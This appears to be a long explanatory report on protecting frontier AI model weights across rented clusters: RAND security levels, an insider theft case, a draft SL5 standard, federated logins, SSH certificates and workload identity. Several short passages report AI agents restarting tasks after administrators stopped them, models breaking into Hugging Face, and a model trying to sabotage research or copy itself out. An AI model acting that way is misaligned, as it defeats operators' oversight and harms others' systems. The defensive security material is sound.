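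A lab's possible attackers include criminals, competitors, foreign intelligence services and its own employees. A lab that rents also has to consider the provider's staff, the provider's other customers and the landlord's technicians.

### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for stating how much protection a lab wants comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. After interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers a system should withstand.

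| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | one login for many systems, a second proof of identity besides the password, only the permissions each person needs |
| SL2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort | weights on servers only, hardware security keys, a log of every sensitive action |
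| SL3 | cybercrime syndicates and insiders | central storage for weights, narrow software interfaces to them, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state hacking groups | isolated storage for weights, special hardware for outside connections, four independent layers |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

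Each level includes the measures of those below it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND offers the levels as a guide for security teams and not as a certificate, which seems right given these disagreements.

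For a lab with many suppliers, the most useful part of the report may be its list of 38 routes to the weights. Two of them are extra copies with weaker protection and alternative login schemes with weaker checks, and each new supplier tends to add one of each. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also lists both.

A lab with one poorly secured site will usually reduce its risk more by removing the weights from that site than by improving the others. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary lab, keeps the same weights in all five of its environments, and the yearly chance of theft is 2% in four of them and 10% in the fifth (these figures are invented). If the risks are independent, the chance of losing the weights somewhere in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.90, or about 17%. Halving the risk in all four better environments lowers this to about 14%, while deleting the copy in the worst one lowers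 it to about 8%.

### An insider at Google

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and a criminal case in California supports their view. The US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from the company's network and put them in his personal cloud account. The pages described Google's TPU and GPU systems and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. During those months, Ding was discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and setting up another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

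A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would, but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

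Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the August ruling as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". This helped Ding's defence, but it should worry a security engineer, because a disorganised thief still collected documents for about 11 months. As far as the charges show, Ding didn't take any weights. He was a real employee with a working account, so a stronger login wouldn't have stopped him, and closing his account on his last day would have come too late. To stop someone like Ding, a company has to limit which files each employee can open and where copies can go.

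### Where the labs stand

In 2024 RAND judged that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It also thought that nobody could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

More recent evidence is limited. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on the views of more than 20 people from industry, government and research, and concluded that governments, AI labs and other organisations have yet to adopt systematic, lasting security practices. Several of the team work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to labs and could profit from the recommendations. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Their conclusion is about the field as a whole, not any particular lab.

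No lab seems to have a public, independent rating against RAND's scale, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what labs say they are aiming for. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied a stricter set of protections called ASL-3 to a new model. Under its policy at the time, these were meant to stop most criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company. That falls somewhat short of SL3, which is meant to cover insiders. The faults that SemiAnalysis found at GPU clouds in 2026 suggest that some rented sites would struggle to meet SL2, whatever the lab does in its own offices.

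### The draft standard for the top level

The most detailed plan for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (March 2026) of the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit group wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI took part, as did the security chief of Fluidstack, Anthropic's data centre partner, but they don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

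Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and can use a state's infrastructure. They assume the lab is close to automating AI research, so its best model is worth more for internal research than for sale to customers.

Such a lab would put its research, training and internal use of protected models on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to any outside network. The network could cover several sites, including offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link would pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the traffic. Every site would have to follow all or an applicable subset of the US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Only people with the highest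 of five internal clearances could enter the protected areas without an escort, and they would always have to enter in pairs. A supplier's technician would need an escort throughout.

Inside this network, the weights would be kept in enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for the systems that use the weights directly. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. A lab may have several enclaves, but no network may connect them directly, and the lab must use encrypted disks to move anything too large for an enclave's restricted outbound link. Enclaves run only tested and signed programs, and nobody may write code interactively inside them. The draft also has rules for verifying accelerators' identities and for which actions need two people's approval.

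Training one model across several sites would be very hard under these rules. In ordinary large-scale training, the machines combine their updates after every step, which is 4,320 times a day if a step takes 20 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts, might work with one exchange a day by disk. They call this speculative and accept that distributed training may prove infeasible.

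They leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, so they might relax the rule if good evidence appears that it can be done. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, reports a related concern from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a draft on AI data centres, NIST warns that training across several sites relies on public high-speed networks, where attackers can intercept traffic.

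### Fewer sites for the most valuable models

A lab that wants SL5 for a model has to keep it in very few places. Better logins can't make up for a provider that controls the management controllers, or for a building that wasn't designed to keep intelligence agencies out. Thiergart and colleagues start with measures like construction and chip design because a lab can't add them at short notice.

With this level of protection, the lab could no longer send its most valuable training job to whichever supplier had free machines. It also couldn't sell answers from the protected model over the internet, since the draft allows no public connection to the network. RAND likewise found that a lab would need new technology to serve customers at SL5, so for now it seems that a model protected at this level can't serve ordinary customers.

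The practical approach is to give different models different levels of protection. Larkfield might let a small published model run anywhere and restrict the model it sells to environments that have passed an SL3 review. It could confine its unreleased research model to its own site and, after a stricter review, the leased hall. These decisions should come before any work on logins, because they determine which environments need the expensive measures. The software that places jobs then has to enforce them, because otherwise someone in a hurry could put the research model on a free cluster that isn't approved for it.

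### What companies have promised and what the law requires

Many labs have published safety frameworks, which are company policies on managing severe risks from their models, including theft of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. It says most such measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are turning some of them into law.

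The promises are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't simply due to an impossible standard. The scores cover all kinds of risk and measure only what companies wrote down, so a lab with a poor score could still have good security. But outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a promise that uses phrases such as "may consider", and some companies have weakened their promises without explaining why.

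The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can show it complies by signing the Act's code of practice and sending its framework to the EU's AI Office. The code's safety and security chapter asks companies to name the attackers their security should stop, including insiders. The measures it lists include a register of every place that stores unreleased weights, and a lab that has mapped its environments already has most of that register.

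California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and covers models they use only internally. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, by insiders as well as outsiders. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what counts as a violation. For comparison, Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI $1 million about every 14 minutes at full capacity. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to commit to little in those frameworks.

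NIST's draft on AI data centres is voluntary for private companies. Wiley Rein expects that the final version may end up in government contracts, as earlier NIST guidance has. The draft, the EU code and SB 53 do not specify how a lab should coordinate access across its suppliers.

### What a unified model has to handle

The lab can now write down what its access model must do. For a lab with several suppliers, the list should include at least these conditions:

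- An engineer has one identity in every environment, and one action removes her access to all of them.
- Every job and service has its own identity, so that nobody needs to lend it a personal key.
- A machine proves which machine it is before it receives weights or credentials.
- A supplier's technician works under his own name, on named machines, for a limited time.
- An AI agent has its own identity, a link to the person or job that started it, and no more access than its task needs.
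- A cluster with no route to the internet can still check identities.
- A job can run for weeks without a credential that lasts for weeks.
- The lab can connect a new supplier within days and cut one off within hours.

AI agents are on the list because they now act for people on many systems. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third among the most important priorities that Gekker and colleagues collected. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model as a kind of insider if it tries to sabotage research or copy itself out, although their first draft has no measures specific to that threat.

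Some of these conditions conflict. A cluster with no internet route can't check with the central identity provider whether Maria still works at the lab, so it has to accept her signed credential until it expires. If credentials last eight hours, she may keep access for up to eight hours after she leaves, unless someone updates the cluster another way. Shorter credential lifetimes reduce that delay but require more renewals. A six-week job with one-hour credentials needs about 1,000 of them, and a single failed renewal could stop thousands of accelerators. Larkfield might reasonably choose eight hours for an engineer and one hour for a job that can read the weights, with several attempts at each renewal.

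### Three designs

A lab can put a central gateway in front of all its environments. People and programs send their requests to the gateway, which checks who is asking, applies the lab's rules and passes the request on, usually with its own credentials. The lab writes each rule once and gets a single log. But the gateway can only check what passes through it. Training jobs read data far too fast to send it all through a central service, and a technician working directly on a server bypasses the gateway. The gateway is also an attractive target because it holds credentials for everything behind it. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* reports that NIST calls the AI gateway, which stands in front of a model service, "a critical security chokepoint", and the description also fits this design.

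With federation, the lab's identity provider verifies who someone is, and each environment controls what that identity may do. For example, AWS checks the signed identity and applies AWS policies, while a Kubernetes cluster applies its own rules. Data moves at full speed because it doesn't pass through a central service. However, the lab has to translate every rule into several policy languages and test that the translations have the same effect, which is difficult when "read-only" means different things on different clouds. Slurm clusters and management controllers may need extra software to take part.

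The third option is to keep separate accounts in each environment and use checklists, tickets and scripts to keep them consistent. Most organisations probably start this way. It works with any system, even a management controller that accepts only a local password.

| | One gateway | Federation | Separate systems kept in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to set up | high | moderate, plus work for each environment | low |
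| Cost of adding a supplier | a network route and a connector | a trust link and a translated set of rules | a full set of accounts |
| Coverage | only what passes through the gateway | systems that accept outside identities, and others with adapters | everything, but unevenly |
| Damage if an attacker takes one environment | mostly that environment | mostly that environment | mostly that environment, unless someone reused a password |
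| Damage if an attacker takes the central service | every environment behind it | every environment that trusts the issuer | none, unless one script has administrator rights everywhere |
| Effect if the central service fails | new requests stop | work continues until credentials expire | none |

The table's entries are judgements based on how the designs work, since there seems to be no published comparison at the scale of a frontier lab. Separate systems usually turn out worse than the table suggests. Their advantage is that an attacker can't open every environment by taking over one central service, but with them Larkfield had a 97% chance of leaving at least one former employee with a working account. Adding a sixth environment used by half the staff would mean 300 more accounts for administrators to create and later remove, whereas with federation it would mean one more trust link and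 one more set of rules.

Federation is probably the best basis for most of a lab's machines. It suits fast data traffic, and the big clouds and Kubernetes already support it. A small gateway makes sense for management controllers and SSH logins to bare metal, where there is little traffic and the machines' own controls are crude. Anything that still needs a local account should have a named owner and a review date.

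At SL5, however, an air-gapped network can't use an identity provider on the internet, so it needs its own issuer, and the lab should want that separation. The lab can still have one access model by using the same names and rules on both sides of the gap, without making every machine trust the same server.

### A proposal for a single identity layer

Avirneni's proposed Identity Control Plane, mentioned earlier, combines federation with a few gateways. It converts the identities of people, programs and automated processes into a common form. For automated work, a service called a broker issues a short-lived token that records who is acting, from which system, in which environment, when and for what purpose. A policy engine, software that evaluates written rules, checks the token and the circumstances before allowing an action. A proxy does the checking for older systems that can't read the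 tokens.

The design's most attractive feature is that engineers could test a rule before it takes effect. They could check whether a planned job would have permission to run, or replay last month's requests under a new policy to see what would have changed. This would be useful to a lab that runs jobs for weeks, because it might otherwise discover a bad rule only when a job stops. A lab could also adopt the design in stages, starting with access for programs and adding access for people later.

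Avirneni estimates that a broker would take 50 to 100 milliseconds to issue a token and that a policy decision would take less than 10. These figures are theoretical, and they don't show how many requests the system could handle at once. Suppose 20,000 machines restart after a power failure and each needs a token. A broker that takes 100 milliseconds per token and handles one request at a time would need 33 minutes to serve them all. A hundred such brokers in parallel would need 20 seconds, if no shared component slows them down.

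The paper acknowledges that an overloaded broker or policy engine could delay access, and that badly drawn trust boundaries could grant too much access. It reports no tests on accelerator clusters, on rented bare metal or at anything close to a frontier lab's scale. The idea is plausible because its separate parts are in use elsewhere. A lab that likes it should try it on one cluster, including a full restart, before relying on it for its most expensive training job.

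## Giving people one identity on every cluster

Under federation, Maria signs in once in the morning at Larkfield's identity provider. Her tools then have to convert that sign-in into credentials, which differ between a cloud, a Kubernetes cluster and a bare-metal server.

### From a hardware key to a cluster

Maria starts at the identity provider's sign-in page, where she enters her user name and touches a hardware security key, a small device plugged into her laptop. The device signs the provider's random number and the address of the website her browser is on. If a thief has lured her to a copy of the sign-in page, the signature covers the copy's address and the real provider rejects it. A six-digit code doesn't protect her from this, because she can type it into the copied page.

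The token the provider then issues lists Maria's groups and names the one system it is for, called the audience. Without the audience field, a badly run cluster that received her token could use it to impersonate her on another cluster.

To work in a public cloud, Maria uses the token to take on a role. On AWS, her command-line tool sends the token to a service that checks its signature, audience and expiry, and issues a temporary credential for the role if the role's policy allows her to use it. Larkfield should make sure AWS records her name with the session, or the logs may show only that somebody used the role.

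A Kubernetes cluster can accept the token directly if an administrator has configured it to trust the provider. Maria's tool sends the token with every command. The cluster checks it, reads her name and groups from it, and applies its own permission rules. After the token expires, her commands fail until the tool fetches a new one. The administrator also chooses which field of the token serves as her user name, so she will have two user names if one cluster uses her e-mail address and another uses her staff number.

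SSH servers don't normally accept these tokens, so Larkfield needs a certificate issuer, a service that turns a sign-in into an SSH certificate. Maria's tool sends the issuer her SSH public key and opens a browser window for her to sign in. The issuer checks the resulting token and signs a certificate that links the key to Maria and expires at a set time. Her private key stays on the laptop.

### What an SSH certificate contains

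OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH software, describes its certificates as "a key, some identity information and usage options" signed with another trusted key. Miller (2026), in *SSH Certificate Format*, a draft internet standard, defines each field. Maria's certificate might look like this:

| Field | Maria's certificate | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | the partner of the private key on her laptop | lets the server check that she holds the private key |
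| Serial number | 48213 | matches a login to the issuer's records |
| Role | user | separates people's certificates from those that identify servers |
| Identifier | Maria, staff number 317 | gives the logs a readable name |
| User names | maria | lists the accounts she may log in to |
| Valid after and before | 09:00 to 17:00 today | sets the start and the expiry |
| Critical options | office network only | restricts use; a server must refuse the certificate if it doesn't understand one |
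| Extensions | may open a terminal | allows extra features; a server ignores any it doesn't know |
| Signer's key and signature | Larkfield's issuer | shows who vouches for everything above |

When Maria connects, the server checks the certificate's signature against the signer's public key, which an administrator has stored on the server. It also checks that the current time falls within the certificate's dates, that "maria" is among the certificate's user names and that she is connecting from a permitted address. Finally, her laptop signs data unique to this connection to prove that she holds the private key, so a thief who has copied only the certificate can't log in.

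The server doesn't need a list of users' keys because the certificate identifies the key's owner. GitLab's *User lookup with the OpenSSH AuthorizedPrincipalsCommand* explains that users can't fake that information without the signer's private key. If Larkfield had 2,000 bare-metal servers and gave all 600 employees access to each, it would have to maintain 1.2 million entries with ordinary SSH keys. With certificates, each server stores one signer's key, which doesn't change when an employee joins.

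The server still needs a Unix account for Maria, and even with certificates, two clusters can give the same user number to different engineers. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian system in which one identity service holds all users and groups and supplies the Unix accounts to every machine. The service also stores users' SSH public keys, so the cluster doesn't need certificates. Deleting a user from a central key store takes effect as soon as the machines update their copies, whereas a certificate keeps working until it expires. But the machines must be able to reach the store, while a cluster that has lost its link to the lab can still check a certificate. For scattered rented clusters, it makes sense to combine certificates for login with a central source of user numbers.

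Two certificate fields can cause problems. Miller's format allows an expiry value that means "never", so a badly configured issuer can produce permanent credentials that look like temporary ones. The list of user names can also be empty. *User certificates with empty principals?*, a message on OpenSSH's mailing list, notes that one manual page describes such certificates as valid for everyone, while according to another, servers refuse them. The message identifies only one case where they might work, which is when somebody has added the signer to an account's own key file without restricting the names. Larkfield should search for such entries, because they bypass the central configuration.

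A certificate also identifies a person but doesn't specify which machines she may log in to. In *SSH certificates*, another message on the list, an administrator wants two users' certificates to work only on a particular group of servers, and finds that restricting the user names doesn't achieve this. Larkfield could use a different signing key for each cluster, so that a certificate for one cluster doesn't work on the others.

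Separate signing keys would also limit the damage from the worst failure of this design, the theft of a signing key. Whoever has the key can create a certificate for any user, with any expiry date, and every server that trusts that signer will accept it. A login may reveal the theft if its certificate has a serial number, name and dates that don't match anything in the issuer's records. Larkfield can only spot that if it collects logs from both the issuer and the servers and compares them.

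### A national supercomputer's login system

The best-documented example of this approach on bare metal is Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia Grace-Hopper GPUs. The security requirements described in *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) included multi-factor login, time-limited tokens, and protection against state-sponsored hackers and corporate espionage. The machine's users work for hundreds of different organisations, so in that respect its login problem is harder than a lab's.

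The login services run in Amazon's cloud, away from the supercomputer, so an intruder who takes over a machine in Bristol doesn't get the signing key. A researcher runs a small program called Clifton on her laptop. It opens a browser window, where she signs in with her ordinary university account through MyAccessID, a European service that relays logins from universities. The certificate issuer, Conch, receives her name and list of projects and signs her SSH key. *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*, a guide from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), gives the certificate's lifetime as 12 hours. Her connection then passes through a single hardened jump host, a server that only relays SSH connections, and reaches a login node where she can submit jobs.

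Each account belongs to one person on one project. A researcher with two projects has two accounts, and each works only on the machines that its project may use. This partly solves the mailing-list administrator's problem, and it keeps two projects' files separate even when the same person works on both.

About 20 administrators join a separate private network and authenticate with a separate identity provider. Williams (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust*, explains that each administrator's access is specific to a role, and an administrator who also uses the machine has an ordinary account for that. There is no global administrator. Logs go to an off-site security centre, and people outside the team operate switches that can cut the system off from the network even if an intruder has taken over every administrator's account.

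The team built all this in under six months, which suggests that a well-funded lab could do the same. It could also reuse the software. Favaro-Bedford (2025), in *Conch-quering Federated Cloud SSH!*, reports that StackHPC, a company that builds research clouds, connected Clifton and Conch to other Slurm clusters. The main difficulty was that each service describes its users with different fields, which somebody has to match up by hand. A lab can expect the same work each time it adds a supplier.

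The full Isambard-AI machine opened to users in summer 2025. *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later it had about 3,800 users on 850 projects, more than 100 users for every member of staff. It still uses the 12-hour certificates that BriCS described in October 2024. *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026) lists federated identity and the auditing of access as working in February, but the connection to commercial cloud services as still in progress. A lab with five kinds of environment needs that connection, so Isambard-AI is better evidence that federated logins work on bare metal than that they work across many suppliers.

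The team is also trying out Kubernetes alongside Slurm. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, describe a design in which an outside organisation controls its own users and data in a sealed-off part of the machine, while Bristol supplies the hardware. They had to change how users are identified on the high-speed network. The network software normally uses Unix user and group numbers, but a program inside a container (a package of the program and everything it needs to run) can alter its own numbers. The modified software instead uses an identifier that the host sets from outside the container. Any lab that runs containers on bare metal should check whether its network and storage still rely on a number that a job can change.

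The centre's documents describe several problems with the login system. According to BriCS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an invitation fails if it uses the everyday form of someone's e-mail address and their university has registered another form. Some universities have little or no support for MyAccessID, so their researchers may need an "account of last resort" that doesn't depend on the university's login. These accounts should get extra checks, because the university can't end a departing researcher's access just by closing their university account. When a certificate expires, one popular Windows program that BriCS covers fails to connect without showing a message, so the first sign of the problem may be a help desk request from a user who doesn't know the cause.

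AI agents are a newer problem. Gilham and colleagues found that some users' agents restarted tasks as soon as administrators stopped them, and that others overloaded the scheduler with constant queries. An agent that uses a researcher's login appears in the logs as the researcher. BriCS's *Using AI agents with Isambard* tells users not to give agents their SSH private keys or a persistent connection, which is a reasonable stopgap until agents have their own identities.

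### How long a certificate should last

Certificate lifetimes vary widely. Imperial College London's certificates are valid for 24 hours, twice as long as Isambard-AI's, according to openheartdevelopers' *Log in to an Imperial computer via SSH (OPKSSH)*. Fastone's *SSH Certificates*, the manual for a commercial cluster platform, gives a default of three months and says customers can't change it. The issuer sets the lifetime, and Clifton's documentation tells users to expect anything from an hour to a week.

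If a thief copies Maria's private key and certificate at a random moment while the certificate is valid, on average half its lifetime remains. That is six hours for a 12-hour certificate and about 45 days for a three-month one. The three-month certificate is hardly better than the permanent key it replaces, because 45 days is ample time to copy a set of weights.

Very short certificate lifetimes take up staff time. If Larkfield's 600 employees each sign in once a day and it takes 20 seconds, they spend a total of a little over three hours a day signing in. With one-hour certificates and an eight-hour day, they would spend nearly 27 hours. The lab could renew certificates automatically while a browser session lasts, but then a thief who controls the laptop could renew them too. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen copy works, but does much less against someone who is still on the machine.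 Some SSH software can keep the private key in a hardware device, which prevents copying, though Miller notes that these key types aren't yet standard.

With the eight-hour certificates suggested earlier, Larkfield's engineers sign in about once per working day. If a lab finds eight hours too long for access to weights, it can issue a separate, shorter-lived certificate for that access and keep the eight-hour one for other work.

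If certificates last too long, the logs will include logins by people who have already left the staff list. If they expire too soon, people will look for ways round the limit. The simplest is to leave a connection open, because a session can outlast the certificate that started it. BriCS forbids persistent sessions on its login nodes for this reason, and its rule against getting round the time limit explicitly covers AI agents. If a growing number of sessions are older than the certificate lifetime, the limit is inconveniencing people without restricting their access.

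### Access on request

Maria's certificate proves who she is, but the lab still has to decide whether she should be able to open the weights at any time or only when she needs them. With standing access, an intruder who takes over her account can use every permission she has ever received. With access on request, the intruder has to request it first, and somebody may notice.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes in unusual detail how a frontier lab managed identity and access on its research clusters, which then ran on Azure with Kubernetes. OpenAI used Entra ID for identities and had built a service called AccessManager to control what employees could reach. Employees requested access to a resource, and a written policy determined who could approve the request. Access to storage that held model weights needed approval from several people, and access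 to sensitive resources expired after a set time.

OpenAI also connected GPT-4 to AccessManager to suggest roles. People often ask for a broad role because they don't know a narrower one exists, and a model that can search the whole catalogue could well help them find it. The model could also suggest the wrong role, so OpenAI relied on the employee, and on approvers where the policy required them, to catch mistakes.

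That account is now out of date, and OpenAI's more recent job advertisement for its identity team refers to several clouds. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August after OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face, describes how the company had since reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges, remove shared services that might be vulnerable and strengthen the boundaries between systems. The post doesn't mention AccessManager. A request system covers only the permissions that somebody has moved into it, and OpenAI evidently still had standing access to remove two years after describing a service designed to make access temporary. Some of that access may have belonged to programs.

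The rules for who may approve access matter as much as the software. Under *AI Sandbox* (2026), a plan for a shared AI computing platform, nobody may approve their own request. Time-limited access expires automatically and needs fresh approval, and the operators review everyone's access each quarter. These rules take little effort, and a lab could adopt them before it builds anything like AccessManager.

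Having to request access would probably have hindered Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who collected confidential files for 11 months, but might not have stopped him. A colleague might well have approved a plausible request from a real employee. But each request would have left a record with a stated reason, and Ding would have needed reasons for many files.

Larkfield could give Maria standing permission to run jobs on a development cluster and require a request for anything that exposes unreleased weights. It should then watch how people use the system. Approvers who accept nearly every request within seconds aren't reading the requests. If Maria renews the same grant every week for six months, she in effect has standing access, and the lab should either make it permanent and protect it properly or find out why her work needs it. Standing permissions that nobody has used for months are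 the obvious candidates for removal.

### Whether approvals slow research

Researchers object that all this wastes their time, and they may be right. OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But those standards also required the company to isolate risky programs, cut off internet connections and pause whole categories of work, and OpenAI gave no separate figure for approvals. There seems to be no published measurement of how long researchers at any frontier lab wait for access.

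Universities have published evidence on related questions. University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* reports that accounts, storage and permissions are set up automatically within seconds of somebody approving a project. The delay therefore comes from the human decision, which better software won't remove. *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication* (2019) describes an MIT cluster that moved 93% of its active users to logins from outside identity providers and received only positive feedback. The people who built the system wrote that account, and it covers signing in, not waiting for approval. Still, it suggests that researchers don't mind single sign-on and may prefer it.

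A few requests made at night would probably cause more delay than all the others combined. As an invented example, suppose Larkfield's researchers make 100 requests a week, of which 95 take half an hour each and five arrive at night and wait 12 hours each. The 95 ordinary requests cause 47.5 hours of delay in total, and the five late ones cause 60. The delay is worse if reserved accelerators stand idle while someone waits. Larkfield would therefore gain more from having approvers in several time zones than from making ordinary approvals faster. It should also let people renew a grant before it expires, so that a long experiment doesn't stop because an approver is on holiday.

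In its 2024 account, OpenAI accepts that research sometimes needs exceptions, with other controls to make up for them. This is sensible, because people will make their own exceptions if a lab never allows any. Each exception needs an owner and an end date so that it doesn't stay in place by default. If many of last year's exceptions are still on the list, the normal route is too slow or too narrow.

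### Administrators

An administrator who uses the same account to read e-mail and to change the settings of 2,000 servers is an easy target, because one successful trick gives an attacker access to both. With a separate account used only for administration, an attacker who steals the everyday password doesn't gain control of the cluster.

Isambard-AI goes further by giving administrators a separate identity provider. An attacker who takes over the system that signs in thousands of researchers gains no administrator accounts, and administrators can still log in to repair that system if it fails. The drawback is that people who leave have to be removed from a second system too. That is manageable for 20 people, but Larkfield shouldn't take it on for all 600.

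Having no global administrator can also delay repairs, because a fault that involves the network, the storage and the login system may need three people, and one of them may be asleep. The rule can also leave some people with global powers. A cloud account usually has an owner's login that can override every role, and someone who can edit the roles can often give themselves more. Larkfield should find out who holds those powers and treat them as global administrators, whatever their job titles.

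Separate accounts fail when administrators under pressure start using the powerful account for ordinary work because it has every permission they need. The signs are administrator accounts that run training jobs or stay logged in all day. If a team can't do its work without constantly using the powerful account, its roles are probably too narrow.

### Contractors

A lab can give a contractor an account at its own identity provider or accept a login from the contractor's employer. If the lab issues the account, it controls how the contractor signs in and can require a hardware key, but it has to find out when the contractor leaves so that it can close the account. If it accepts the employer's login, access ends when the employer closes the contractor's account, which the employer has its own reasons to do promptly.

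A lab that accepts an employer's login depends on that employer's security. *The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, describes how the laboratory's supercomputing centre compared the two approaches before it accepted outside logins. The centre limited its pilot to US Department of Energy facilities and members of an established academic network. It also used a signal in the login showing whether the user's home institution had performed a multi-factor check. A lab could demand the same signal from a supplier and refuse logins without it.

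A strong login doesn't prove that the employer checked who the person was when it created the account. AAF (2025), the organisation that runs Australia's academic login federation, announced work with the country's national computing centre on stronger identity checks for researchers, government staff and industry users. The project was exploratory, so identity checking seems less settled than login security.

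To manage outsiders, BriCS requires every user to have a valid professional or institutional e-mail address, and the institution accepts liability for what that person does. Someone who leaves the institution must leave the service, though a university can keep a former student on as an official visitor. The project's leader is responsible for removing people, but this depends on the leader noticing that someone has left, which is unreliable on a busy project.

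For a few individual contractors, Larkfield should create its own accounts, each with an employee as sponsor and an expiry date no later than the end of the contract. Federation is better for a large supplier whose staff change, with access limited to named people. In either case, the lab should forbid shared accounts, because contracting firms are tempted to share one login among a team. BriCS also forbids shared accounts, except by agreement. Warning signs include an account active in two cities at once, an expiry date that someone keeps extending, and a sponsor who no longer works at the lab.

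## Giving jobs, services and AI agents their own identities

Maria can touch a security key when she signs in, but a training job that restarts overnight has nobody to do that for it. The simplest solution is to give the job its own key, but anyone else who can read the place where that key is stored can copy it. Larkfield could keep the key in a secrets manager, a service that gives passwords and keys to authorised programs, but the job would need a credential to log in to that service. This need for a secret to obtain the first secret is called the bootstrap problem.

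*Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, describes the usual way for a program to authenticate without a password. The platform that starts the program can already identify the machine it is on and the account it runs under. The platform can sign a statement of those facts, and other systems can accept that statement instead. The program then has a workload identity, which belongs to a running program or job (a workload) rather than to a person.

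Public clouds and Kubernetes have built-in ways to give programs an identity. A program on a cloud's virtual machine can request a token from a network address that works only from inside that machine, and Kubernetes puts a signed token in a program's file system when the program starts. Rented bare metal has no platform that can confirm a program's identity until someone installs one.

### How SPIRE identifies a program

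The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, or SPIFFE, is a set of open standards for naming programs in the same way on every platform. A job at Larkfield might be named `spiffe://larkfield.example/train/atlas/reader`. Here, `larkfield.example` is the trust domain, which covers all the machines and programs whose identities one issuer signs. Larkfield chooses the path that follows it. A program proves its name with a certificate or a signed token.

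SPIRE is the project's own software for issuing these credentials. It has a central server, which holds the signing keys, and a small helper program on every machine called a SPIRE agent, which has nothing to do with AI agents. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* sets out how they work together:

1. An administrator registers each program with the server. The entry contains the program's name and the facts that must be true of it, such as its group of machines, its Unix account or its Kubernetes namespace.
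2. The SPIRE agent starts and proves to the server which machine it is on. On AWS it presents an identity document that the server checks with AWS. On bare metal it can use a key in a security chip, or a one-time code from an administrator.
3. The server gives the SPIRE agent a certificate of its own, and sends it only the entries for programs that may run on that machine.
4. The SPIRE agent obtains certificates for those programs in advance and keeps them ready.
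5. A program connects to the SPIRE agent on its own machine and requests its identity, without presenting a password.
6. The SPIRE agent gets the program's process number from the kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses the number to look up the program's account, group and file path, or its details in Kubernetes.
7. If these facts match an entry, the SPIRE agent hands over the certificate and its private key.

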